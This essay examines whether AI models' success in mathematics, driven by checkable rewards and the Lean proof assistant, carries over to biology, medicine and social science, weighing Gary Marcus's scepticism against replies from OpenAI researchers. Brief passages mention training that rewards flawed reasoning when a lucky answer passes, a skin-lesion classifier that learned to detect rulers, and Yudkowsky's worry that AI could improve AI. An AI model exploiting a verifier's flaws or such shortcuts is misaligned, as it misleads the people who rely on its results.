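# Does expertise in mathematics transfer to sciences without clear verifiable rewards?

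## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Within a few years, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, went from doing school arithmetic to helping solve mathematical research problems that had been open for decades. One reason is that a program can often check whether a mathematical answer is right, so a developer can have a model attempt many problems and reward the correct attempts. Biology, medicine and the social sciences mostly lack such automatic checks. Observers disagree about how widely the new ability applies. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that it does not extend much beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding.

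Two announcements in November 2026 show the contrast. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program checks every step of a formal proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its shared library of formalised mathematics, mathlib, certified the proof as correct a day later. On November 25 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, posted *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity in empty space. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa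 GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra helped with some of the calculations and proofs. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that physicists have no equivalent of Lean to check whether the theory is true, and that it so far predicts nothing anyone can measure.

Even a flawless derivation would not show that a physical theory is true. *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), a Science 2.0 article by a theoretical physicist, points out that a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours. Only observation can show whether it describes ours.

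### How training on checkable answers works

A base model is a language model trained to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. It produces likely text, but The Indian Express' *When machines do math* stresses that such text is not guaranteed to be true. Developers therefore train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate worked solutions written by people or other models. Developers can also train it using scores from a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which answers people prefer.

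Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a mechanical check, such as a match with a known result, a passed test or an accepted formal proof. The verifier is whatever accepts or rejects the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training openly available models, named the method and used it on roughly 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. For grade-school word problems, the program extracted the last number in the model's response and compared it with the answer key. The mechanical check worked better alone than when combined with a reward model's score.

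One round of RLVR goes as follows. Suppose the problem is how many positive whole numbers divide 360, and the answer key has 24. The model writes eight attempts, each a full chain of working that ends in a number. Two end in 24 and score 1. The other six score 0. A common recipe, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, then gives each attempt an "advantage", a measure of how much better or worse it did than the group:

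advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.1875, so the standard deviation is its square root, 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, about +1.7, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.43, about −0.6. This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of attempts. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the choice of convention matters. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give a standard deviation of 0.46 and advantages of about +1.6 and −0.5.

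The training program then adjusts the model so that every token (a word or piece of a word) in the two right attempts becomes somewhat more likely, and every token in the six wrong ones less likely. The version in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also caps the gain from shifting these probabilities in any single update, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The program then moves on to the next problem.

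The mark applies to the whole attempt, so if one of the successful attempts reached 24 through two mistakes that cancelled out, those mistakes get the same +1.7 as sound steps would. The problem is worse when the verifier accepts wrong answers. The share of wrong answers it accepts is its false-pass rate, and if that rate is high, training often rewards wrong answers.

The model also learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every score then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes a milder form of this, in which most attempts at a hard problem score 0 and the group gives little guidance. When just one of the eight attempts is right, it gets a large advantage of +2.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among GRPO's biases, since dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight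 to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right.

So the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which raises the question of how much ability it adds. Training that brings out an ability the base model already had is called elicitation. The Decoder's *So-called reasoning models are more efficient but not more capable* reports an early test by Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models when both had only a few tries at a problem, but the base models did better with many tries. That looks like elicitation, though the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the training used only two narrow sets of mathematics problems, too few to show the limits of the method.

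### What it takes to check an answer

RLVR needs a verifier that is cheap, fast and rarely wrong, because training uses it repeatedly. Methods of checking answers differ enormously in cost, speed and accuracy. The ranking below is approximate.

| Way of checking | Cost per answer | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof in a proof checker | Little to run, often a lot to write | Seconds to about a day | The code proves something other than the claim people have in mind |
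| Match with a known final answer | Almost nothing | Under a second | Bad reasoning with a lucky result; a right answer in an unexpected format |
| Software test | Low | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
| Expert with a rubric (a list of weighted criteria) | Skilled working time | Hours to weeks | Experts disagree, or miss a plausible mistake |
| Laboratory experiment | Staff, materials, equipment | Days to years | Noise, faulty set-up, rival explanations of the same result |
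| Verdict of a field | The work of many people | Years to centuries | Early verdicts that later evidence overturns |

Formal proof ranks highest for reliability, but until recently it took a great deal of work. The mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that formalising a one-page textbook proof takes days or even weeks, even when all the necessary concepts are already in the computer. Models can now write much of the code. The remaining weakness is that the code may not prove what people think it proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper.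 In the Riemann case there was less room for a mismatch in the statement being proved, because Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis for mathlib before Alpöge had a proof.

Answer keys and software tests can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Tulu 3* reports that scores on competition mathematics sometimes rose by up to 10 points when the marking program looked for the final answer in three formats instead of one, because it had been missing correct answers. The smaller *Tulu 3* model scored 83.9 percent on a standard programming benchmark and 79.2 percent on a version with additional tests. Most of that gap probably comes from wrong programs that passed the original tests.

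Experiments can verify the answers to many narrow scientific questions, but scientists cannot tell from a failed prediction alone what to change in a theory. Dwarkesh Podcast's *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* gives two examples from astronomy. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers inferred an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury also strayed, and astronomers inferred another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist; general relativity explained the anomaly in 1915. The Sun-centred model of the planets took even longer to confirm. Copernicus's 1543 version predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, so a training reward for accuracy would have favoured the wrong theory at the time. Nobody measured the small yearly shift in the stars that the Earth's motion implies until 1838.

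Mathematics ranks near the top of this scale. The judgments it makes slowly are about questions other than correctness, such as whether a result matters and whether anyone understands it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, asks for publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

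Tasks in theoretical physics cover nearly the whole range. Earlier in 2026, a version of GPT-5.2 helped find a formula for certain interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. This task was checkable, and NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula* describes how the physicists tested the formula against a standard recursion relation and a known constraint on such formulas. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) adds that they spent a week going through the solution, checking calculations by hand and writing it up. The gravity preprint is at the other end of the range. Other work combines both kinds of task. *AI and Chiral Fermions* discusses a preprint by the particle theorist Nathaniel Craig on a mathematical foundation for the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles. Craig picked the problem and the strategy,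 and Astra supplied long rigorous arguments of a kind that Lean can check.

Chemistry comes next, because a chemist can often measure within days whether a reaction gave the intended compound. Biology also has quick assays, but living systems vary more and a single result can have more explanations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, tackled one of biology's easier problems to check, because researchers can compare a prediction with a measured structure. Medical results take longer to check. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-out, has 17 candidate molecules in development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, and researchers will need clinical trials to find out whether any of them helps patients. Social science probably ranks lowest, since researchers can't rerun a recession with a different interest rate.

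This order describes typical research questions, but each of these fields also has tasks with an answer key. A program can recompute the statistics in an economics paper or mark a medical student's dosage calculation. The GPQA benchmark consists of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*, OpenAI reports a score of 92 percent for GPT-5.2, against a human-expert baseline of around 70. This is a strong result, but it covers only questions with known answers.

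### Three separate questions

When people ask whether mathematical expertise transfers, they may mean any of the following:

- Does training on mathematics improve a model's other abilities?
- Is a model that is good at mathematics also good at other sciences?
- Can developers use the training method that worked in mathematics for other sciences?

Transfer, in the strict sense, is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another, so only the question about training on mathematics concerns it. Transfer is near if the tasks are alike, as when practice in algebra helps with calculus, and far if they are not, as when it helps with judging a clinical trial. The *Tulu 3* scores give a rough idea of the difference. After RLVR, the smaller model rose from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on grade-school word problems and from 42.0 to 43.7 on competition problems, both of which were in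 its training. It fell from 68.7 to 68.2 on a broad test of school and professional subjects and rose from 65.8 to 66.0 on a set of mixed reasoning puzzles, so there was almost no far transfer. But these scores are weak evidence, because this was a short run on a small model and the training mix also included prompts about following exact instructions.

The scores of finished commercial models cannot settle whether expertise in mathematics transfers to other sciences, because laboratories train these models on many subjects at once. The physicist writing for Science 2.0 worked for leading laboratories through the contractors Outlier and Mercor, teaching models to reason through problems in both physics and mathematics. The laboratories also have a motive to keep adding science, since Hindustan Times suggests that this may be the best way to improve their models. A model trained on both subjects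 may do well in physics entirely because of its physics training, so high scores in both don't show that either subject helped the other. Transfer can also occur without producing a high score. Training in mathematics might improve a model's biology from very poor to poor, which would be real transfer even though the model would still be too weak to help a biologist.

Whether RLVR can be used in other fields depends mostly on verifiers. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, argues that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to automate. For tasks that are hard to verify, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*, he sees only imitation and the hope that skills generalise. On that view, far transfer matters most in fields where RLVR cannot be used. But if someone builds a good enough verifier for chemistry, a model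 could become strong at chemistry by training on chemistry problems alone, and transfer from mathematics would hardly matter.

Optimists tend to conflate these claims. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* summarises the views of OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who hopes that the long, self-correcting reasoning that proofs require will carry over to biology and materials science. He also says that OpenAI's training methods are general, so progress in other sciences should follow. The first claim is about transfer and the second is about reusing a technique, so either could be right while the other is wrong. Testing for transfer requires a controlled comparison between two copies of the same base model, where one is trained further only on mathematics and both are then tested on something other than mathematics.

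## The sceptical argument and the reply to it

The best-known sceptic on this question is Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. Since the late 1990s he has argued that neural networks, the kind of program behind language models, do badly on problems unlike those they trained on. His argument about checkable answers is more recent.

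### Marcus's case

Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, noticed that every company building reasoning models, which spend extra computing time on each question, was showing off results on mathematics and coding benchmarks. He thought this was probably because developers can generate huge amounts of verified data in those two fields. He expected the approach to work much less well on open-ended problems.

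In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, nearly all produced by an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how the model worked, how it was trained or how often it failed, so outsiders had "zero idea" how far the result would generalise beyond mathematics. He allowed that the system might be a real step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people, but said it might also be just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data.

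Marcus leaned further towards the second reading after the Riemann announcement. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he stressed that Alpöge and Claude had depended on Lean and on mathlib, more than two million lines of formalised mathematics that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people had written over several years. Medicine has nothing comparable, and he presumed that mathlib would be of little value in biology, business or robotics. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, which amazed people but, in his view, didn't generalise to much else. He also pointed out that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. That is a fair correction to people who thought the AI had worked alone, but it matters less for other sciences, since biology has talented experts too.

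Marcus says he predicted all this in 2024, and his newsletter piece from that December, *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, supports him. OpenAI had just demonstrated o3, an early reasoning model, and Marcus observed that nearly everything in the demonstration was mathematics, coding or IQ-style puzzles. He suggested that o3 might work only where developers could generate many practice problems in advance. So far he has been right about which fields would lead. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) draws a far more alarming conclusion from the proof, but it also names mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity as the fields where AI has advanced tremendously in the past year. In all three, a program can often check whether an attempt has succeeded. But Marcus predicted only which fields would gain most, not how far behind the others would be.

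Marcus's forecasts about mathematics itself were much worse. In *Math is hard* (2023), he argued that language models would not truly understand multiplication however much data they trained on. In September 2024, according to Häggström, he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. In June 2025, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he approvingly quoted an engineer's remark that language models are "decent solvers of already solved problems". By the end of 2026, models had helped to solve many previously unsolved problems. These results are strong evidence against his older argument about unfamiliar problems, at least within mathematics, but not against the argument about checking, which predicts success there.

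Marcus (2026) says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he has campaigned for nearly a decade for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Lean is a symbolic system, so he has a reason to give it much of the credit for the successes.

### The argument in steps

Marcus has not laid the argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. AI became good at mathematics because programs could check its answers.
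2. Most questions in biology, medicine and the social sciences have no such check.
3. Ability that depends on checking does not carry over to work without it.
4. So success in mathematics tells us little about how AI will do in those sciences.

Premise 1 is plausible, but Marcus's own complaint about secrecy weakens it. If OpenAI has not said how it trained the model, nobody outside the company knows how much the training relied on Lean. Premise 2 is broadly true, though every field has some exceptions.

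The argument depends most on premise 3, but Marcus offers the least evidence for it. The closest he comes is an essay written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that success at individual tasks, including open problems in mathematics, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. This seems right, but it shows only that we can't infer skill in biology from skill in mathematics, not that the skill is absent. Doubt about premise 3 is enough to support the cautious conclusion in step 4, but the stronger claim that AI will do badly in biology requires the premise to be true.

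The argument also fails to distinguish between two jobs that a checker does, which are marking attempts during training so that the model can improve and picking out the right answers when the model is in use. Suppose a model proposes twenty explanations for why a drug fails in some patients. If the problem is the lack of a checker in training, the true explanation probably won't be among them, because the model never had enough marked practice at this kind of question. If the problem is the lack of a checker in use, the true explanation may well be among them, but finding it could take twenty studies.

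These two versions of the argument make different predictions:

| | No checker during training | No checker in use |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained further only on mathematics | Gains little or nothing in biology | May gain a lot, but users can't easily tell which answers to trust |
| A strong mathematical model without Lean | Still does well, because it has already learned the skill | Produces more errors that nobody catches |
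| A good new verifier for training in one science | The model improves sharply in that science | Helps users only if they can run the check too, or if the model becomes reliable without it |
| Evidence that would count against it | Large gains on tasks far from anything with a mechanical check | Single answers, with no check at the time, that later prove right about as often as checked ones |

Both versions of the sceptical argument could be true of the same field, but they need different experiments. A controlled training run can test the version about training. To test the version about use, someone has to follow up a model's unchecked answers and count the mistakes.

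For its October release, OpenAI had the model try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), from the AI newsletter thezvi. The model used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. Even if each of the 722 manuscripts solved a separate problem, the success rate would be 18 percent. Lean makes it easy to find the successes. In medicine, sorting 700 good answers from more than 3,000 bad ones could take longer than the original research, unless the model can identify its good answers.

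OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, all from a group without Lean proofs. Three is a small number, but the pattern is what the version about use predicts. Reading the papers is a poor substitute for a formal check. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that when its author asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the results, the model called at least one of the prominent ones "a serious hallucination". Either the proof or the model's judgement of it was wrong, and a reader who can't check the proof can't tell which.

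### Others who doubt that the ability spreads

Several researchers who are much less hostile to language models have made related claims. In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei used the name "verifier's law" for the idea that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify. Andrej Karpathy has made nearly the same claim about verifiability and automation. If they are right, AI should generally improve sooner in fields where answers are easier to check, with chemistry ahead of clinical medicine and both ahead of social science. This prediction is more useful than a simple divide between mathematics and everything else.

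Karpathy also thinks verifiability helps explain why people disagree so much about AI. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports his view that people who have tried only free chatbots remember silly mistakes, while people who pay for the best coding models have watched them restructure an entire code base in an hour. Verifiability explains only part of this difference, since the free models were also older and weaker. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding researchers and has no obvious motive to belittle its methods.

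Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, comes closest to supporting premise 3. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes him as saying in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that the problem is fundamental. Sutskever now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, so he may benefit if investors think the usual methods are missing something. He is also comparing models with people, and a model could generalise worse than a person and still get some benefit in biology from its training in mathematics. It could make up for poor generalisation by training on far more material than any person could read.

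According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Karpathy coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to describe how models do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. In the Yale Review essay, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. She cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, because small kiwis still count. The models did substantially worse on problems with such details than on the originals.

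That study is from 2025 or earlier, so its results may not hold for later models, but Mitchell's main point doesn't depend on it. When a person wins a medal in mathematics, we can reasonably guess that they would be good at physics, because in people the two abilities tend to go together. We have no such track record for AI, so we have to test its ability in physics separately. Mitchell was still arguing in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI doesn't think or reason as people do. She also advocates that AI researchers use the kind of control experiments that psychologists use with babies and animals.

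Another of her examples shows why an answer key may be less helpful in medicine than in arithmetic. Researchers trained a neural network to classify images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was highly accurate, but it relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Even if every label had been correct, the training would still have rewarded the network for detecting rulers.

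When Elon Musk greeted the Riemann proof as a sign of superintelligence, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that AI still cannot manage "level-5" driving, meaning driving without human help anywhere a person could. NDTV (2026) quotes him saying that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Others answered that a 17-year-old also has 17 years of experience of the world, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun has a public position to defend, since he co-wrote a 2022 essay claiming that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

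His driving example supports the idea that AI is jagged, but it is a problem for the argument about checking, because driving is fairly easy to score, since the car either arrives safely or it doesn't. If driving has still lagged behind mathematics, something other than the lack of a checker must be holding it back, such as the variety of rare situations on the road or the danger of practising where mistakes kill people. Something other than the lack of a checker may also be holding back AI in biology.

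### The reply from OpenAI and others

Sébastien Bubeck and his OpenAI colleague Ernest Ryu reject premise 3. The Decoder reports that Bubeck expects mathematics to teach self-correction, because a single mistake invalidates a whole proof, and he hopes this skill will carry over to other sciences.

Self-correction could make a model much more reliable on long tasks. If a model makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps, and the mistakes are independent, it gets through a hundred steps without error only 37 percent of the time. If it learns to catch and repair nine in ten of those mistakes, it succeeds 90 percent of the time. This calculation is not specific to mathematics, since a biologist who plans a long series of experiments also needs every step to fit with the others. Even a small improvement in catching errors could therefore make a large difference in biology if it carries over from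 mathematics.

But the errors may be of different kinds. In mathematics, a mistake often leads to a contradiction that a careful reasoner can find. A false belief about which cells produce a certain protein can fit into a consistent argument, and the model may be unable to discover the mistake until someone does an experiment. Bubeck's argument is therefore more convincing for the parts of science that consist of long reasoning than for those that depend on finding new facts.

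Ryu's experience supports both sides. He used ChatGPT to solve a 42-year-old problem about Nesterov's method, a technique for speeding up optimisation. It took him twelve hours over three evenings, after he had spent more than 40 hours without AI and made no progress. He acted as the verifier, catching errors and steering the model towards promising ideas. An expert can do this in any science, which suggests that a model can be useful without a mechanical checker. But the result depended on his expertise, and Bubeck and Ryu warn that the long AI-generated proofs non-mathematicians post online are usually wrong.

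Both men were speaking on OpenAI's own podcast, and the company has much to gain if people see mathematics as the route to AGI. Information Age notes that this idea could help OpenAI before its planned stock market launch, which could value it at up to $1.4 trillion. Bubeck also has a mixed record. Many readers took one of his posts to mean that OpenAI's models had produced new proofs for ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had mostly found existing solutions in the literature. He says they have since produced more than ten solutions that are new and worth publishing.

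The recent history of mathematics gives the reply some support that doesn't depend on OpenAI's claims. In July 2025, after AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt listed obstacles to AI doing high-quality research on its own, including long-term planning and "unclear rewards" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Competition problems take about an hour and a half each, while research takes months or years and nobody can mark a half-finished idea right or wrong. Models overcame many of these obstacles within about a year. Skills they had learned on clearly marked problems may have transferred to research, as Bubeck would expect, or the laboratories may have found ways to train on research problems directly. The laboratories haven't published enough to tell which, and in either case a program could still check the finished proof.

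Another response is that one can accept most of the sceptical argument and still worry that AI's limit to checkable fields might not last. After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that the methods should generalise to "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). He thinks this includes making AI better at making AI. Häggström likewise argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. If they are right, AI could use its strength in a checkable field to build systems that do better in the other fields. This depends on AI research being easy enough to check. A developer can quickly measure whether a program runs faster, but judging whether a new system would make a good biologist is as hard as checking work in biology.

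In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) objects that sceptics keep changing the test AI has to pass. He recalls that twenty years ago even conservative computer scientists would have agreed that it would be time to panic if AI solved one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. Now that OpenAI appears to have solved one, he says, many of them claim they never doubted it and name some new feat as the real test. He calls this a "neverending shell game" and includes himself among those who were wrong for years.

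The charge fits part of Marcus's record. Besides his forecasts about mathematics, he has listed everyday failures that later models fixed. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong forum post, repeats some of his questions with OpenAI's o1, which included all fifty states in a table of the United States where an earlier model had left several out. But Marcus had published the argument about checking by February 2025 at the latest, before the Riemann proof. He also agreed to a test in advance by making a bet on ten tasks with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

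Even if every sceptic had changed their test for intelligence, that would not show whether skill in mathematics transfers to biology. People in 2006 thought proving a great theorem would be a good test of general intelligence because the humans who do so are intelligent in many other ways. Mitchell argues that this link may not hold for AI. Aaronson could fairly answer that nobody said so until AI started proving theorems. The best remedy is to specify the tests outside mathematics now, before anyone knows the results.

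### The Deep Blue comparison

By comparing AI's success in mathematics to Deep Blue's, Marcus claims that it came from brute force, that the system was built for one purpose, and that little else will follow.

Brute force explains some of the results better than others. Aaronson puts the computing cost of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem at $15 million or more. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved a 50-year-old conjecture about graphs in about an hour. In the Riemann case, Alpöge says Claude came up with important ideas that astonished him, though he works for the company that makes Claude. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and judged them using chess knowledge that its programmers had built in. No programmer gave Claude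 comparable instructions for the Riemann hypothesis.

The claim about a single purpose is weaker still. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the models that have solved mathematical problems also write software and prose. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's general models, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in July 2026. The model behind the Riemann proof is unreleased, so outsiders can't test how broad its abilities are. The comparison with Deep Blue suits Lean and mathlib much better than the model, because those tools are specialised, and Marcus is right that they would be of little direct help to a doctor. However, laboratories train these models on many subjects, so the model's range doesn't show that training in mathematics improved anything else.

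Others have used the history of games to make the opposite point. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, quoted in Scientific American, called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", meaning that it would change how people think about machine intelligence. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, prefers a comparison with Move 37, a surprising move that Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo could play only Go, so the comparison illustrates originality better than range. DeepMind later used a version of AlphaGo's training method for chess and shogi, but each new system had to learn its game from scratch. Only the method transferred, and only to other games where a program can tell who has won.

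## How a proof checker turns many attempts into a result

AlphaGo could learn from millions of games against itself because a program could determine who won each one. Lean can similarly check any number of attempted proofs in mathematics without a mathematician reading them. How much of AI's recent success this explains depends on how often Lean accepts a wrong proof and how good the attempts are to begin with.

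### What Lean checks and what mathlib supplies

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that software was correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A small core program, the kernel, checks the proofs. In Lean, every mathematical statement is a "type", or kind of object, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this to mark proofs automatically. The computer works out the type of each proof it receives and compares it with the statement.

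For example, the proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a short function that takes a pair, a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns it in reverse order. The kernel confirms that the output is a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. If the function returned the pair in its original order, its type would be wrong and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks a research proof in the same way, but with far more steps.

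It therefore doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof, as long as the kernel works. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, stresses that the kernel is small and that anyone can export a proof and check it with a different program. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. In July 2026, one such bug led Lean to accept a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof failed once the developers had fixed the bug.

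mathlib supplies definitions and theorems that people have already written in Lean, so a proof about prime numbers doesn't have to start by defining numbers. Lean's website lists algebra, analysis, topology and probability among the fields it covers, and by May 2025 it held more than 210,000 theorems. Loeffler and Stoll added the basic theory of the Riemann zeta function and its relatives, the Dirichlet L-functions. They also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. Maintaining all this took work as well. As Computational Complexity recounts, a new version of Lean could break theorems written for the old one, and volunteers had to keep repairing the library until the language settled down.

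### Building a long proof from short ones

Mathematicians usually divide a long proof into lemmas, smaller results that together imply the main one. Lean can check each lemma separately. Prove2Me, an open platform on which AI agents write Lean proofs, is designed around this separate checking. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a theorem about cubes in many dimensions. The corners of an n-dimensional cube are strings of n zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in one place. The theorem is that any set containing more than half of the corners includes a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set.

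The proof uses four lemmas:

- A certain table of numbers, or matrix, contains 1 or −1 wherever two corners are neighbours and 0 everywhere else.
- Half of the matrix's eigenvalues, numbers that measure how much it stretches things in particular directions, are √n and the other half are −√n.
- If we keep only the rows and columns for more than half of the corners, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is still at least √n.
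- In any such matrix, some corner has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.

An agent can write a "proof-sketch" that derives the theorem from lemmas that are still unproved. Lean checks the derivation, and other agents then work on the lemmas. Whatever passes goes into a shared library for later proofs. If an agent proves that a lemma is false, the sketch has to derive the theorem without it.

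Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas and a model has an even chance of proving each one on any attempt. If it has to write the whole proof in one go, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If Lean checks each lemma separately and the model keeps those that pass, it needs an average of 40 attempts at individual lemmas. A biologist can also test a long argument one step at a time, but each step may take weeks.

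Before AI, people did this by hand. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof he had doubts about, which took roughly eighteen months. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents, coordinating through Prove2Me, had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, using about 30,000 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a five-year project with the same goal, confirmed the result. But the agents were following a proof that mathematicians had known for decades. Lean doesn't identify which lemmas are worth proving, and a model can fill a library with correct lemmas that don't contribute to a larger result.

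### Why the false-pass rate matters so much

Suppose a model makes N attempts at a problem. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right attempt, and f its false-pass rate. On average, N·p attempts are right and N·p·t of these pass. The other N·(1−p) are wrong and N·(1−p)·f of these pass. Dividing the right answers that pass by all the answers that pass cancels the N and gives

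share of accepted answers that are right = p·t / (p·t + (1−p)·f)

Now suppose that only 1 attempt in 10,000 is right and that the verifier accepts every right one, so t = 1. A million attempts then give the following results:

| False-pass rate | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | About 100 | About 50% |
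| 1 in 100 | 100 | About 10,000 | About 1% |

A verifier that catches 99 percent of wrong answers still leaves the user here with about a hundred wrong answers for every right one. Making more attempts doesn't improve that ratio, because it doesn't depend on N. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many right and wrong answers, and somebody would have to sort through them all.

With a perfect verifier, more attempts always raise the chance of success. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the chance of at least one success is 63 percent after 10,000 attempts and over 99 percent after 50,000, and the first answer to pass is certain to be right. If the verifier passes 1 percent of wrong answers, an answer will typically pass within the first hundred or so attempts and will almost certainly be wrong. Rejecting right answers is much less harmful. If a verifier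 rejected every wrong proof but also half of the right ones, the model would need twice as many attempts, but it could still trust any proof that passed.

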